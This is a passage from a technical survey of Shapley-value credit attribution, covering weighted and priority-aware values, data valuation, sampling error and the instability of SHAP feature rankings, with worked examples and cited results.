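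There is also no neutral score for tuning the weights. Kwon and Zou concede that researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate feature attributions, and they suggest developing different weights for different uses. Data valuation also requires choosing a utility. Better size weights can reduce the noise in a ranking, but they don't determine which utility to use. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) proposes a way to measure how robust a ranking is when the utility changes. For a given semivalue, it represents each training example as a point in a space where each utility corresponds to a direction, and a user can see how far the direction can turn before the ranking changes. It also reports a 2025 argument by Diehl and Wilson that semivalue-based data values can be arbitrary and open to manipulation when the task does not determine the utility.

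## Giving contributors unequal priority (from Kalai and Samet to 2026)

Semivalues weight coalition sizes the same way for every contributor, so two contributors who add the same amounts always get the same credit. Priority weights remove this guarantee by making some contributors likely to join earlier than others, for example because other owners copied their data or one feature causes another.

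### Weighted Shapley values

Shapley proposed a weighted version of his value in 1953, and the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet developed it further in 1987. It starts from unanimity games, in which a coalition is worth 1 if it includes every member of a set $T$ and 0 otherwise. The ordinary Shapley value divides the 1 equally among the members of $T$. The weighted version gives every contributor a positive priority weight $\lambda_i$ and divides the 1 in proportion to these weights:

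$$\phi_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_{j \in T}\lambda_j} \quad \text{for } i \in T$$

Any value function with $v(\emptyset) = 0$ is a sum of unanimity games, each multiplied by the Harsanyi dividend of its set. Because credit is additive, the shares in unanimity games determine the credit in every game.

Averaging marginal contributions over random join orders gives the same result if each order is drawn from last to first. The last contributor is drawn with probability proportional to priority weight, the second-to-last is drawn the same way from those who remain, and so on. In a unanimity game, the last member of $T$ to join receives the 1, and contributor $i$ is that member with the probability given in the formula. A contributor with a larger priority weight therefore tends to join later, although the name suggests the opposite.

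The same priority weights can give a contributor nearly all the credit in one game and little in another. Suppose contributors A and B have weights of 9 and 1, so A joins last with probability 0.9, and a completed project is worth 1. If the project needs both of them, whoever joins last completes it and gets the credit, so A's expected share is 0.9. If either of them is enough, whoever joins first gets the credit, so A's expected share is only 0.1.

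### Sweeping the priority of the large contributor

In the example of 71 contributors with a quota of 51, let the large contributor have priority weight $\lambda$ and each small one a weight of 1. As before, the large contributor is pivotal if between 21 and 50 small ones join before it. At most 50 join before it if the first 20 backward draws are all small contributors, and at most 20 do if the first 50 draws are. Its credit is the difference between these two probabilities:

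$$\phi = \prod_{k=51}^{70}\frac{k}{k+\lambda} - \prod_{k=21}^{70}\frac{k}{k+\lambda} \approx \left(\frac57\right)^{\lambda} - \left(\frac27\right)^{\lambda}$$

The approximation treats the small contributors as an ocean and the quota as one half. The large contributor is then pivotal if it arrives between times 2/7 and 5/7, and the chance that it arrives before time $t$ is $t^\lambda$.

| Priority weight of the large contributor | Its credit | Effective number |
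|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.3% | 52.8 |
| 0.5 | 30.5% | 10.0 |
| 1 (ordinary Shapley value) | 42.3% | 5.5 |
| 1.4 | 44.7% | 4.9 |
| 2 | 42.8% | 5.3 |
| 5 | 19.8% | 20.6 |
| 10 | 4.6% | 66.2 |
| 30 | 0.03% | 70.0 |

The credit peaks at about 45% when $\lambda$ is between 1.4 and 1.5, and falls towards zero on both sides. Someone who set each owner's priority weight equal to its amount of data, hoping to reward size, would leave the largest owner with almost nothing.

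As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the large contributor always joins first, so its credit is its stand-alone value, meaning its value without anyone else. As $\lambda$ approaches infinity, it always joins last and gets its leave-one-out value. Here both values are zero, because 30 units are too few to reach the quota and the other 70 reach it on their own. Other value functions give different extremes.

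| Value of a coalition with $m$ units | Large one always first | Equal priority | Large one always last |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m$ | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| $\sqrt m$ | 54.8% | 24.0% | 16.3% |
| $m^2$ | 9% | 30% | 51% |
| 1 from 30 units | 100% | 42.3% | 0% |
| 1 from 51 units | 0% | 42.3% | 0% |
| 1 from 80 units | 0% | 29.6% | 100% |
| $m$ with the large one, otherwise 0 | 30% | 65% | 100% |

A contributor earns more credit by joining early when contributors can replace each other, as with the square root, and by joining late when they need each other, as with the quota of 80, where no group can meet the quota without the large contributor.

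### Other distributions of join orders, and the core

The weighted Shapley value belongs to a much larger family, the random-order values, which average marginal contributions over join orders drawn from any chosen distribution. Lee and colleagues restate Robert Weber's 1988 theorem that these are exactly the rules that satisfy efficiency, linearity, the null player axiom and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that nobody gets negative credit if adding members never lowers a coalition's value.

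Without symmetry, someone would have to assign a probability to each of the roughly $10^{102}$ orders in which 71 contributors can join. Weighted Shapley values need only 71 numbers, one priority weight per contributor. Kalai and Samet also allow ordered classes, where everyone in an earlier class joins before anyone in a later one and the weights matter only within a class.

Dov Monderer, Samet and Shapley showed in 1992 that every division in the core, the set of stable divisions, is a weighted Shapley value for some choice of weights and classes. In the three-voter game, the only division in the core gives everything to A, and this is the weighted value when A is in a later class than B and C. They also showed that every weighted Shapley value is in the core if and only if marginal contributions never shrink as coalitions grow. In such games, requiring stability does not rule out any choice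 of priorities.

### Causes before effects

In 2019 Christopher Frye, Colin Rowat and Ilya Feige proposed asymmetric Shapley values for features. Their method takes a causal graph, in which an arrow from one feature to another means the second depends on the first. It then averages only over the join orders in which causes come before their effects, weighting these orders equally.

The effect can be large with the conditional value function. In the earlier model $f = 3x_1$, suppose the unused feature $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. At the input $(1, 1)$, knowing only $x_2$ raises the expected prediction from 0 to 2.4.

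| Permitted join orders | Credit of $x_1$ | Credit of $x_2$ (unused) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| $x_2$ first | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| $x_1$ first | 3 | 0 |

If $x_1$ is postcode and $x_2$ is ethnicity, an auditor could argue that ethnicity influences where people live, not the reverse. Ethnicity then gets 80% of the credit, including any influence it has on the prediction through postcode. If the causal direction is reversed, ethnicity gets none. The causal graph does not rule out other explanations for the correlation, such as family wealth, so the 80% is not a measured causal effect. With the marginal value function, the order in which features join the coalition makes no difference in this model.

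Restricting the orders can also make the calculation easier. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) studies data from a Naive Bayes network, where one feature influences all the others and there are no other connections. For such data, calculating conditional SHAP values exactly is #P-hard even for a model that uses only one feature, so no efficient method exists under standard assumptions.

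Asymmetric values avoid the difficulty if the network also serves as the causal graph. The influencing feature always joins first, so its credit is the change in the expected prediction once its value is known. The remaining features are then independent, and their credits are ordinary Shapley values for independent features, which an existing method computes efficiently for decision trees. The result depends on reading the network's arrows as causes, which Companeetz and colleagues call a modelling simplification unless there is evidence for it.

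For causal graphs shaped like a tree, they group all orders in which the same features come before the feature of interest, because its marginal contribution is the same in all of them. A simplified version of Child, a standard test network, has $7.41 \times 10^{11}$ permitted orders but only about 2,000 groups per feature on average. Finding the groups took less than a second. They prove that a tree with depth $h$ and $l$ leaves has at most $h^l + 1$ groups. They conclude that shallow trees have few groups, but the number of leaves affects the count more than depth does. A tree with a single cause and 70 effects is as shallow as a branching tree can be, and each effect still has $2^{69}$ groups.

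### Original data before derived data

Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley*, apply ordered classes to training data. Original records can form the first class and altered copies of them the second, or each month's data can form its own class. Within a class, all records have the same priority weight. The credits of class $S_k$ then add up to what the class adds to all earlier ones:

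$$\sum_{i \in S_k}\phi_i = v(S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_k) - v(S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_{k-1})$$

Their main example is a market where data creators supply records and a packager processes them and sells the resulting model. A packager who merely duplicates the records gets nothing if the duplicates don't improve the model, and the creators keep the full value of their data.

Creators are less well protected when their data is useless without processing. The axiom that replaces symmetry here covers two contributors who add nothing without each other. If they belong to the same class, their credits are proportional to their priority weights. If they belong to different classes, the one in the earlier class gets nothing. For example, if a hospital in the earlier class supplies raw scans that nobody can train on until a packager labels them, the packager gets all the credit.

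To test the values, Zheng and colleagues added altered or artificial examples to census records, handwritten digits and handwritten characters. Removing the added examples with the lowest asymmetric values improved accuracy more than removing those ranked lowest by data Shapley or leave-one-out. This test suits the asymmetric values because it keeps all the original data in the training set, and those values also measure what each addition contributes when all the original data is already there.

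In another experiment, a decision tree predicted whether hourly traffic on a highway would exceed 3,500 vehicles. Zheng and colleagues started with training data from July and added records from August in order of value. Accuracy peaked after the top 10%, or about 45 records. They found this peak using the test data, so it could be elsewhere on new data, but most of the August records evidently added little to July's.

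### Combining precedence rules with priority weights

Ordered classes cannot describe every relationship between contributors. Suppose B derived its data from A's, while C worked independently. C must join before B if it is in A's class, or after A if it is in B's class, although nothing about how the data was produced justifies either rule.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, accept any set of precedence rules that does not run in a circle, and combine it with priority weights. Orders that break a rule have probability zero. The probability of any other order $\pi$ is proportional to

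$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\lambda_{\pi_t}\,|M_t|}{\sum_{k \in M_t}\lambda_k}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the contributor in position $t$, and $M_t$ is the set of contributors among the first $t$ who could come last in that group without breaking a rule. The size of this set is $|M_t|$. Without the factor $|M_t|$, the formula would give the backward draw among the eligible contributors. The example with A, B and C shows why the factor is necessary.

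| Join order | Backward draw, equal weights | Priority-aware value, equal weights | Priority-aware value, C has weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| A, C, B | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| C, A, B | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Even when all weights are equal, the simple backward draw favours the first order, because B and C are equally likely to be drawn last although B is last in two of the three permitted orders. The extra factor makes the three orders equally likely when the weights are equal. Lee and colleagues want two eligible contributors to have chances in the ratio of their weights, but with the extra factor this ratio holds only for the individual factors in the formula. In the last column, C has twice B's weight, yet each is last half of the time.

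Four of the axioms behind this value, namely efficiency, linearity, the null player axiom and monotonicity, lead to random-order values. A fifth, maximal support, rules out the forbidden orders. It applies to unanimity games for sets that include everyone who must precede any of their members, and it gives credit only to members who need not precede another member. The five axioms still allow many distributions over the permitted orders. To single one out, Lee and colleagues assume that an order's probability is a product of one factor per position. They also require the weights to enter each factor proportionally, and equal weights to make all permitted orders equally likely. These further conditions concern the form of the distribution more than fairness, so the uniqueness result does little to show which rules or weights are fair.

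No weight can reverse a precedence rule, but a very large one moves a contributor as far back as the rules allow, and a very small one moves it forward. If nothing has to follow the contributor, letting its weight grow without limit has the same effect as adding a rule that it must join last. Otherwise, it may not correspond to any rule. If A's weight grows without limit in the example, the order A, B, C keeps a probability of 1/3 and C, A, B gets 2/3. A is not always behind C because A can compete with C for a position only after B has taken a later one.

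With hundreds of contributors, there are too many permitted orders to list. Lee and colleagues start from one valid order and repeatedly propose swapping two random neighbours, unless a rule forbids it. The product of all the $\lambda_{\pi_t}$ is the same for every order, so an order's probability depends only on the average weight of the eligible contributors at each position. A swap changes only one of these averages. If the average changes from $a$ to $b$, the method accepts the swap with probability $a/b$, or always if $a$ is larger. After many steps, the orders appear with the right frequencies, and averaging marginal contributions over them gives the credits.

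### What precedence did to the measured credits

Lee and colleagues tested the method on a simulated market with eight data providers, each with 100 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. One provider, the owner, had original images, and a second had rotated or blurred versions of them. Four more used generative models trained on the owner's images or on the altered versions. A copier duplicated images from the first two providers, and a poisoner did the same but with wrong labels. The value function was the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier on 1,000 test images.

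The next table gives each provider's credit in percentage points of accuracy. The two-class version puts only the owner in the first class. The last column adds priority weights of 32 for the altered images, 1,024 for the copier and the poisoner, and 1 for everyone else.

| Provider | Data Shapley | Two classes | Full precedence rules | Rules and priority weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 9.6 | 52.7 | 52.7 | 52.7 |
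| Altered images | 11.5 | 4.7 | 9.3 | 5.5 |
| Four generative models together | 49.5 | 24.5 | 20.6 | 24.1 |
| Copier | 8.5 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Poisoner | 1.8 | −1.8 | −1.4 | −0.9 |
| Effective number of providers | 7.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Nearly all of the change in concentration comes from letting the owner join first. The owner gets 52.7 points under all three priority schemes because that is the stand-alone value of its images. The finer rules and the weights only redistribute the other 28 points. On CIFAR10, the owner's credit rose from 9.4 to 50.8 points, and the effective number fell from 7.6 to 1.6.

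Lee and colleagues report that increasing the priority weights progressively suppresses the credit of the altered images, the copier and the poisoner, but in their figures this is true only of the altered images. The poisoner's credit rose from −1.4 to −0.9, because a contributor who joins later also does less damage. Someone who sets a high weight to penalize harmful data can therefore reduce the penalty instead.

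They also applied the method to the 12 features that a neural network used to predict, from American census data, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They tried two sets of rules. The first put four demographic features before the other eight. The second came from asking ChatGPT for plausible relationships and was more detailed, with rules such as education before occupation. The credits differed noticeably between the two sets, although the model and the value function were the same. Changing a single rule in the detailed set usually moved the credits by less than 5%, but a few rules had a much larger effect.

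With the detailed rules, Lee and colleagues varied one feature's priority weight at a time between 1/256 and 256, which they call priority sweeping. The credits of marital status and capital losses stayed fairly stable, while those of native country and household relationship changed the most. Joining later reduced the credit of age, sex and race and increased that of occupation.

Capital gains got more credit at both extremes than with equal weights, the opposite of what happened to the large contributor in the voting game. On average, it added 0.0184 to the predicted probability of the correct answer if it joined before both marital status and capital losses, and 0.0181 if it joined after both. It added only 0.0166 if it joined after marital status but before capital losses. This middle position accounted for 39% of the orders with equal weights but does not occur at either extreme. The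 differences are small, but they show that credit partway through a sweep can fall outside the range between the values at its two ends.

### Priorities that run in a circle

Some priorities contradict each other. People may prefer the first of three language models to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. No order satisfies all three preferences, so they cannot all serve as rules in the priority-aware value.

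In May 2026, Lee and colleagues published a generalised version that discourages violations instead of forbidding them. Let $\omega_{ij}$ be the strength of the case for $i$ joining before $j$, and let $V(\pi)$ be the sum of these strengths over all the preferences that order $\pi$ violates. With equal priority weights, the probability of an order is proportional to

$$e^{-\beta V(\pi)}$$

where $\beta$ sets how much violations matter. If the three preferences above all have strength 1, three of the six orders violate one of them and the other three violate two. At $\beta = 1$, each of the better orders has a probability of 24% and each of the worse ones 9%. As $\beta$ grows, only the orders with the smallest total violation remain. Unequal priority weights add a correction at each position, much as in the earlier formula. When the preferences contain no circle, the limit for large $\beta$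 is the priority-aware value of the earlier paper.

Lee and colleagues used this method to divide credit among 20 language models, such as GPT-4 and Claude v1. For 80 two-part prompts, another model combined the answers of a coalition's members and scored the result from 1 to 10. The coalition's value was the average score. The preferences came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models, and the strength of each preference was the winner's share of the comparisons minus one half. The priority weights instead favored open-source models, to see how far one can get with them before paying for others. A parameter $\alpha$ controlled how strongly the weights moved open-source models to the front.

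| Setting | Leading model | GPT-4's credit |
|---|---|---|
| No priorities | GPT-4 | 1.26 |
| Human preferences only ($\beta = 32$) | GPT-4 | 6.85 |
| Both ($\alpha = \beta = 32$) | Guanaco-33B, with 3.98 | 1.05 |

With strong human preferences, GPT-4 gets more than five times as much credit as the runner-up, and at least 68% of the total, since no score can exceed 10. GPT-4 wins most of its comparisons, so it nearly always joins early, and its answers alone are good enough that later models can add little. The other paid models gain nothing comparable.

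When both priorities are strong, the preference for open-source models outweighs the human preferences. Lee and colleagues explain that it acts on every model directly, whereas the human preferences mainly favour a few frequent winners. Setting $\alpha$ equal to $\beta$ also doesn't give the two aims equal importance, because being open-source counts as 1 but winning every comparison against another model counts as only 0.5.

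### Who sets the priorities

One argument for dropping symmetry is that equal priority is not neutral, because it counts orders in which a copy exists before its original or a person's occupation comes before their education.

The objection to unequal priority is that whoever sets the priorities decides the answer. In the market for digit images, the precedence rules raised the owner's share of the total from 12% to 65%. Among the language models, the choice of priorities determined which model ranked first. In both cases, the contributors and the value function stayed the same.

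This objection has less force against precedence rules than against priority weights. A market can check upload dates, licences and processing records to find out which dataset came from which, and owners can dispute the evidence. It is much harder to say what evidence would justify a weight of 1,024 instead of 100. A larger weight can also either raise or lower credit. Lee and colleagues suggest giving less trusted or riskier data a larger weight so that it joins later. This lowers the data's credit if it duplicates what others have, but raises it if the other data needs it to be useful, as happened with the contributor who got 0.9 in the two-person project.

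Lee and colleagues accept that the evaluator has to choose how to balance different priorities. In their view, the data cannot identify the right balance, and there is usually no further task to test the choice against, because the credits are the final product. They therefore recommend running a priority sweep and reporting a range of credits instead of a single number.

A sweep can find contributors whose credit hardly depends on the choice of weights. But varying one weight at a time can make the credits look more stable than they are. In the voting game with a quota of 51, the large contributor never gets more than 45% of the credit when only its own priority weight is varied. But if half of the small contributors have very low weights and the other half very high ones, the large contributor always joins after 35 of them and gets all the credit.

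A range is also of limited help for paying contributors, because each payment has to be a single number. The data owners could agree on the rules and weights before anyone calculates the values. Their choice would still affect the result, but nobody could pick the weights after seeing who would benefit.

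## Estimation error and unstable rankings when credit is concentrated

Even when people agree on the value function and the priorities, they usually have to estimate the credits because there are too many coalitions to evaluate. Two people using the same method can therefore get different credits, and even a different top-ranked feature or training example.

### Four reasons why two calculations disagree

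| Source | What differs between the calculations | What more computation does |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition sampling | The join orders or coalitions that the method happens to draw | Shrinks the error towards zero |
| Background sampling | The rows of data that replace absent features | Removes the error once every available row is in use |
| Retraining | The model, because of random starting points or different training data | Gives a better average over possible models |
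| Value function | What a coalition's value means | Nothing |

An applicant rejected by a bank wants an explanation of the model that made the decision, so it is not an error if retraining would change the feature credits. In data Shapley, by contrast, every coalition's value comes from a training run, so randomness in training adds noise to the credits. Averaging several runs per coalition reduces this noise but multiplies the compute by the number of runs. The Banzhaf value is also less sensitive to this noise than the Shapley value.

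The marginal and conditional value functions each have their own exact credits, so more sampling cannot determine which function to use. It only makes the estimated credits for the chosen function more precise.

### Sampling join orders

The simplest estimate draws $m$ random join orders and averages what a contributor adds in each. In the example of 71 contributors with a quota of 51, exactly one contributor is pivotal in each order. A contributor's estimated credit is therefore the fraction of orders in which it is pivotal, and the standard error follows from the binomial distribution:

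$$\text{SE}(\hat\phi_i) = \sqrt{\frac{\phi_i(1-\phi_i)}{m}}, \qquad \frac{\text{SE}(\hat\phi_i)}{\phi_i} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\phi_i}{m\,\phi_i}}$$

The large contributor's exact credit is 30/71, and each small one's is 41/4970. With 10,000 orders, this gives:

| | Large contributor | Each small contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Exact credit | 42.3% | 0.82% |
| Expected number of pivotal orders | 4,225 | 82 |
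| Standard error, in orders | 49 | 9 |
| Standard error relative to the credit | 1.2% | 11% |

Even 100 orders would be enough to settle the top position, because the large contributor would be pivotal in about 42 of them and a typical small one in one or none.

The seventy small contributors have equal credit by construction, so any ranking among them is due to chance. In a sample of 10,000 orders, the highest of them will typically be pivotal in about 105 and the lowest in about 62, so one appears to have 1.7 times as much credit as the other. A chart of the "top 20 contributors" would show one real leader and nineteen others chosen by chance. Sampling a million orders would reduce the relative error to 1.1%, but the ranking of the small contributors would still be random.

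Measures of concentration are less sensitive, because they don't depend on which small contributor has which estimate. With 10,000 orders, the estimated effective number is still about 5.5. But with few orders, noise makes credit look more concentrated than it is. At a quota of 100, all 71 contributors have equal credit, but an estimate from 100 orders would give an effective number of about 42, because some contributors happen to be pivotal several times and others never are.

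### Precision when there are many owners

In data valuation, an estimation error that shrinks to zero as more owners join can still be too large, because the values shrink as well. Tamine and colleagues showed that the value of an owner whose data stands out shrinks like $\log I / I$, where $I$ is the number of owners, so the relative error goes to zero only if the absolute error shrinks faster than that. An absolute error of 0.001 is about a seventh of $\log I / I$ when there are 1,000 owners, but slightly exceeds it when there are 10,000.

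For permutation sampling, if no marginal contribution exceeds some fixed limit, the standard error is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt m$. Comparing this with $\log I / I$ gives the condition of Tamine and colleagues for the number of orders:

$$m \gg \frac{I^2}{\log^2 I}$$

The right-hand side is about 470 for 100 owners, 21,000 for 1,000 owners and 1.2 million for 10,000 owners. These figures show how fast the number of orders has to grow with the number of owners, but they don't establish how many orders are enough in a given case.

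Tamine and colleagues point out that the condition is a worst case. In their simulation, the error of permutation sampling fell faster than the bound, because an owner adds little to a large coalition and most coalitions in a random order are large. Their assumptions support a much weaker condition. An owner adds at most a constant divided by $k$ to a coalition of $k$ others, and all coalition sizes are equally likely, so the variance of a single sampled contribution is at most a constant divided by $I$. It is therefore enough for $m$ to grow faster than $I/\log^2 I$, which is only about 120 for 10,000 owners.

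This relief depends on a smooth utility. If the utility has a threshold, a single owner can add the full value even to a large coalition. In the voting game with $I$ owners, a small contributor's credit is roughly $1/I$, so its relative error with $m$ sampled orders is about $\sqrt{I/m}$. For that error to shrink as owners are added, the number of orders must grow faster than the number of owners.

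Group testing, a method from Jia and colleagues, scores random coalitions and uses every result to estimate all owners' values together. For this method, Tamine and colleagues require the square root of the summed squared errors over all owners to shrink faster than $\log I / I$, with a probability of failure that goes to zero. If the errors are similar in size, each owner's error must shrink faster than $\log I / I^{1.5}$. With 10,000 owners, this is a hundred times stricter than the requirement for a single owner's value. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, and they don't say how many coalitions are needed to meet it.

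Estimates of Shapley values need to be more precise for owners with typical data than for owners whose data stands out. The typical owners' values are of order $1/I$, without the logarithmic factor in the others' values, so an estimate can be accurate enough for the few who stand out and still too rough for the majority.

### Testing whether a ranking is real

Someone with only one set of estimates can still check how much of the ranking to believe, using the tests in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024). These tests assume that the estimates are unbiased, independent and roughly normal, with known variances.

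The procedure starts with the feature that has the highest estimate and tests whether its true credit exceeds that of every other feature. Because a feature can rank first by chance, the test accounts for the feature having been selected for its high estimate. If the second-ranked feature is the hardest to distinguish from the first, the test reduces to a one-sided comparison of the two at half the chosen error rate. If the first feature passes, the procedure tests the second against all those ranked below it, and continues down the ranking until a feature fails. A separate test checks whether the $K$ highest-ranked features are the true top $K$, regardless of their order.

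The number of samples needed per feature to separate features $i$ and $j$ is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\phi_i - \phi_j}\right)^2\left(\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2\right)$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of a single sampled contribution, $\alpha$ is the error rate and $z$ is the corresponding point of the normal distribution, 1.96 for an error rate of 5%. Halving the gap between two credits quadruples the work.

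For the large contributor and a small one in the voting game, the formula gives six samples each, which is too few for a normal approximation but shows that the two are easy to separate. Separating two small contributors would take about 97,000 samples each if one's true credit were 10% higher than the other's, and no number of samples would be enough if their true credit were equal.

Goldwasser and Hooker tested the method on neural networks for five datasets, with 30 inputs per dataset and 50 repetitions per input. The error rates never exceeded the chosen level. On German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applications with 20 features, the median number of verified ranks was one at an error rate of 5%. For more than a quarter of the applicants, the test could not verify even the leading feature. The most it verified for any applicant was the first six ranks.

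They also built methods that keep sampling until the test succeeds. Repeating an ordinary test after every batch would produce too many false successes, so one method uses a stricter sequential test and another discards the old samples for the two features it could not separate. For one person in a census dataset, the second method needed only its initial 100 samples for marital status, which ranked first by a wide margin, and used the rest of its sampling to separate features whose scores were closer. The sequential test verified the set of five leading features on all five datasets, but on four datasets it did not verify the order of those features within the available budget.

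These tests account only for sampling error with a fixed model and value function, so a bank could verify a ranking with high confidence and still get a different one after retraining.

### Whether the leading feature survives a new background sample

In practice, SHAP explanations often use a background of about 100 rows. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, tested how much the explanations depend on which rows are chosen. They trained five kinds of model on four datasets and explained each prediction five times, drawing a new background each time. They compared all ten pairs of explanations for each prediction.

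The table shows their results for random backgrounds of 100 rows and FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data.

| Dataset | Features | Pairs with different leading features | Pairs with different sets of three leading features |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 5.9% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 42.9% | 49% |

The leading feature is far more stable than the top three on the first two datasets. On Give Me Some Credit, where the model predicts serious payment problems, the leading feature is only slightly more stable, and it varied across the five explanations for 68% of borrowers. A feature's rank is therefore a poor guide to its stability, which depends on how much more credit it receives than the next feature.

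The credits changed little between runs, so the ranks probably changed because several features had similar credit. Hwang and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not measure the gaps in credit between neighbouring ranks.

They also reran the analysis with larger backgrounds, which helps separate the sources of error. On Give Me Some Credit, SHAP evaluated all 1,024 coalitions of the ten features, so the background was the likely source of the disagreement. With 1,600 background rows, the share of pairs with different top-three sets fell from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, where SHAP also evaluated every coalition, the disagreement nearly disappeared once the background included all 313 training rows. On German Credit, about 9–13% of pairs still differed with the full background, most likely because SHAP evaluated only 1,024 of the 65,536 coalitions.

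More computation therefore helps, but explaining the 9,000 test cases of Give Me Some Credit once, with 100 background rows, took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

A confident prediction can still have an unstable explanation. The model gave one German loan applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. Over five runs, the credit assigned to the loan amount ranged from 0.018 to 0.088, and its rank ranged from first to sixth. The rank of the number of existing credits ranged from second to eleventh. No feature ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs. This applicant was unusual, since the median applicant had three features that ranked in the top three in at least four runs.

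Some explanations are concentrated because the software limits how many features can receive credit, and they can look decisive even if another run would replace half of those features. On a heart rhythm dataset with 278 features, Hwang and colleagues limited each explanation to ten features with non-zero credit. The top-10 share was therefore always 100%, but two runs typically had only about five of the ten features in common. The leading feature differed in 34–38% of pairs of runs, and the top-three set differed in 78–84%.

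### Retraining the model

Hwang and colleagues also compared the effects of changing the background and retraining the model. On the two small datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, retraining generally changed the explanations more. On the two large ones, with about 45,000 rows each, changing the background had the larger effect. One plausible reason is that a small dataset allows more models that predict equally well but use the features differently.

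Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, give an extreme example using data from 72 leukaemia patients with 7,129 gene measurements each. They split the patients into training and test sets in three ways and trained a model on each split. All three models classified the test patients perfectly, but their three most important genes differed substantially. A laboratory that used one of these lists to choose genes for expensive follow-up tests would be relying partly on how the patients happened to be split.

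Their remedy is to retrain the model on many bootstrap samples, which draw rows from the data with replacement, and to summarise how each feature's total absolute credit varies:

$$\text{RoSHAP}_j = (1 - P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

Here $P_{0j}$ is the fraction of runs in which feature $j$ gets no credit, $m_j$ is the median of its non-zero totals, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of its totals. A feature scores highly if it gets credit often, gets a lot of it, and gets a similar amount each time.

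Xiang and colleagues used a simulation with 600 observations and 1,000 features, only ten of which were informative. They compared feature rankings from 1,000 bootstrap runs, ten bootstrap runs, and ordinary SHAP on a single model.

| | 1,000 runs | 10 runs | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative features among the top 12 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Lowest rank of an informative feature | 85 | 317 | 670 |
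| Rank of the strongest feature | 1 | 2 | 669 |

The strong features were again more stable. The four strongest had nonzero credit in all 1,000 runs, while the two weakest ranked features had none in 28% and 37% of runs. Ten runs gave the same top four features in a different order, but one weak feature fell from rank 53 to 317. A modest number of retrained models may therefore be enough to identify the top features, but not to rank the features below them.

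The comparison with a single model probably exaggerates the problem. In that model the strongest feature had zero credit, which never happened in 1,000 bootstrap runs. The model was therefore either an extremely unlikely result or set up differently from the bootstrap runs.

RoSHAP is also unsuitable for measuring concentration. Suppose two features have median credits of 4 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.25. The larger has 80% of the median credit, but the RoSHAP scores are 40 and 4, so its share rises to 91%. Leading features tend to be relatively stable, so the formula usually increases their share.

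### Stable credits for a different question

Summarising the background data before using it can make explanations stable. K-means clustering replaces the random rows with representative points, which Hwang and colleagues found greatly reduced the differences between runs. But the summary changes the value function, so the credits, though stable, can differ from those for the full data.

For decision trees on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the explanations with a K-means background had a different set of top three features from the explanation that used the whole training set as background, compared with 6% of those with a background of random rows. The K-means explanations agreed more between runs, so choosing a method by that agreement alone would favor the one further from the intended credits.

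The conditional value function did not remove the instability either. In a test of FT-Transformer on 79 diabetes patients, the leading feature changed in at least one of five runs for 8 patients with the conditional function and for 11 with the marginal one.

The same caution applies to scores that measure reliability by stability alone. The Explanation Reliability Index of Sengupta and colleagues is

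$$\text{ERI}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta(x)}$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the average distance between the explanation of input $x$ and the explanations after small changes. These changes include noise in the input, a redundant feature, a new version of the model and a shift in the data. A separate variant compares neighbouring moments in a time series. The tests covered brain recordings, motion sensors, electricity demand and photographs. Sengupta and colleagues report widespread instability in SHAP and gradient methods, and higher scores for measures of statistical dependence such as mutual information.

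An explanation that is the same for every input would get a perfect score for robustness to input noise. This may partly explain the good results for mutual information, which describes a whole dataset rather than a single prediction. A correct explanation can also be sensitive. In the lender's model, the credits for an applicant near the cutoff should change when their points change slightly.

With an ordinary distance, the score also depends on the units of the predictions. An average distance of 0.1 gives a score of 0.91, but if the same predictions are expressed in percent instead of fractions, the distance is 10 and the score is 0.09. Because the index summarises all features in one number, it can't show whether the leading features are more stable than the others. Sengupta and colleagues intend the index to complement tests of whether explanations are correct.

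### High credit and importance

Even if the credits are exact and everyone accepts the value function, a high credit doesn't mean that the result depends on that contributor. In the voting game with a quota of 51, the large contributor has 42% of the credit, but the others reach the quota on their own.

Low credit can be just as misleading when contributors are redundant. Suppose one owner's data provides half of a model's performance, and ten other owners hold identical copies of the data that provides the other half. The single owner gets 50% of the credit and each of the ten gets 5%. Removing one of the ten doesn't affect performance, but removing all ten reduces it as much as removing the single owner. A developer who dropped every owner with less than 10% of the credit would therefore lose half of the performance.

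Many developers nevertheless keep the examples with the highest data Shapley values and discard the rest. Early studies produced conflicting results about how well this works. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) showed why it can fail in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*. In their example, a test draws equally on three data sources, A, B and C, and three clients supply training data.

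| Training data from | Performance if each client has one source | Performance if clients 1 and 2 both have A and B, and client 3 has C |
|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Client 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Clients 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Clients 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

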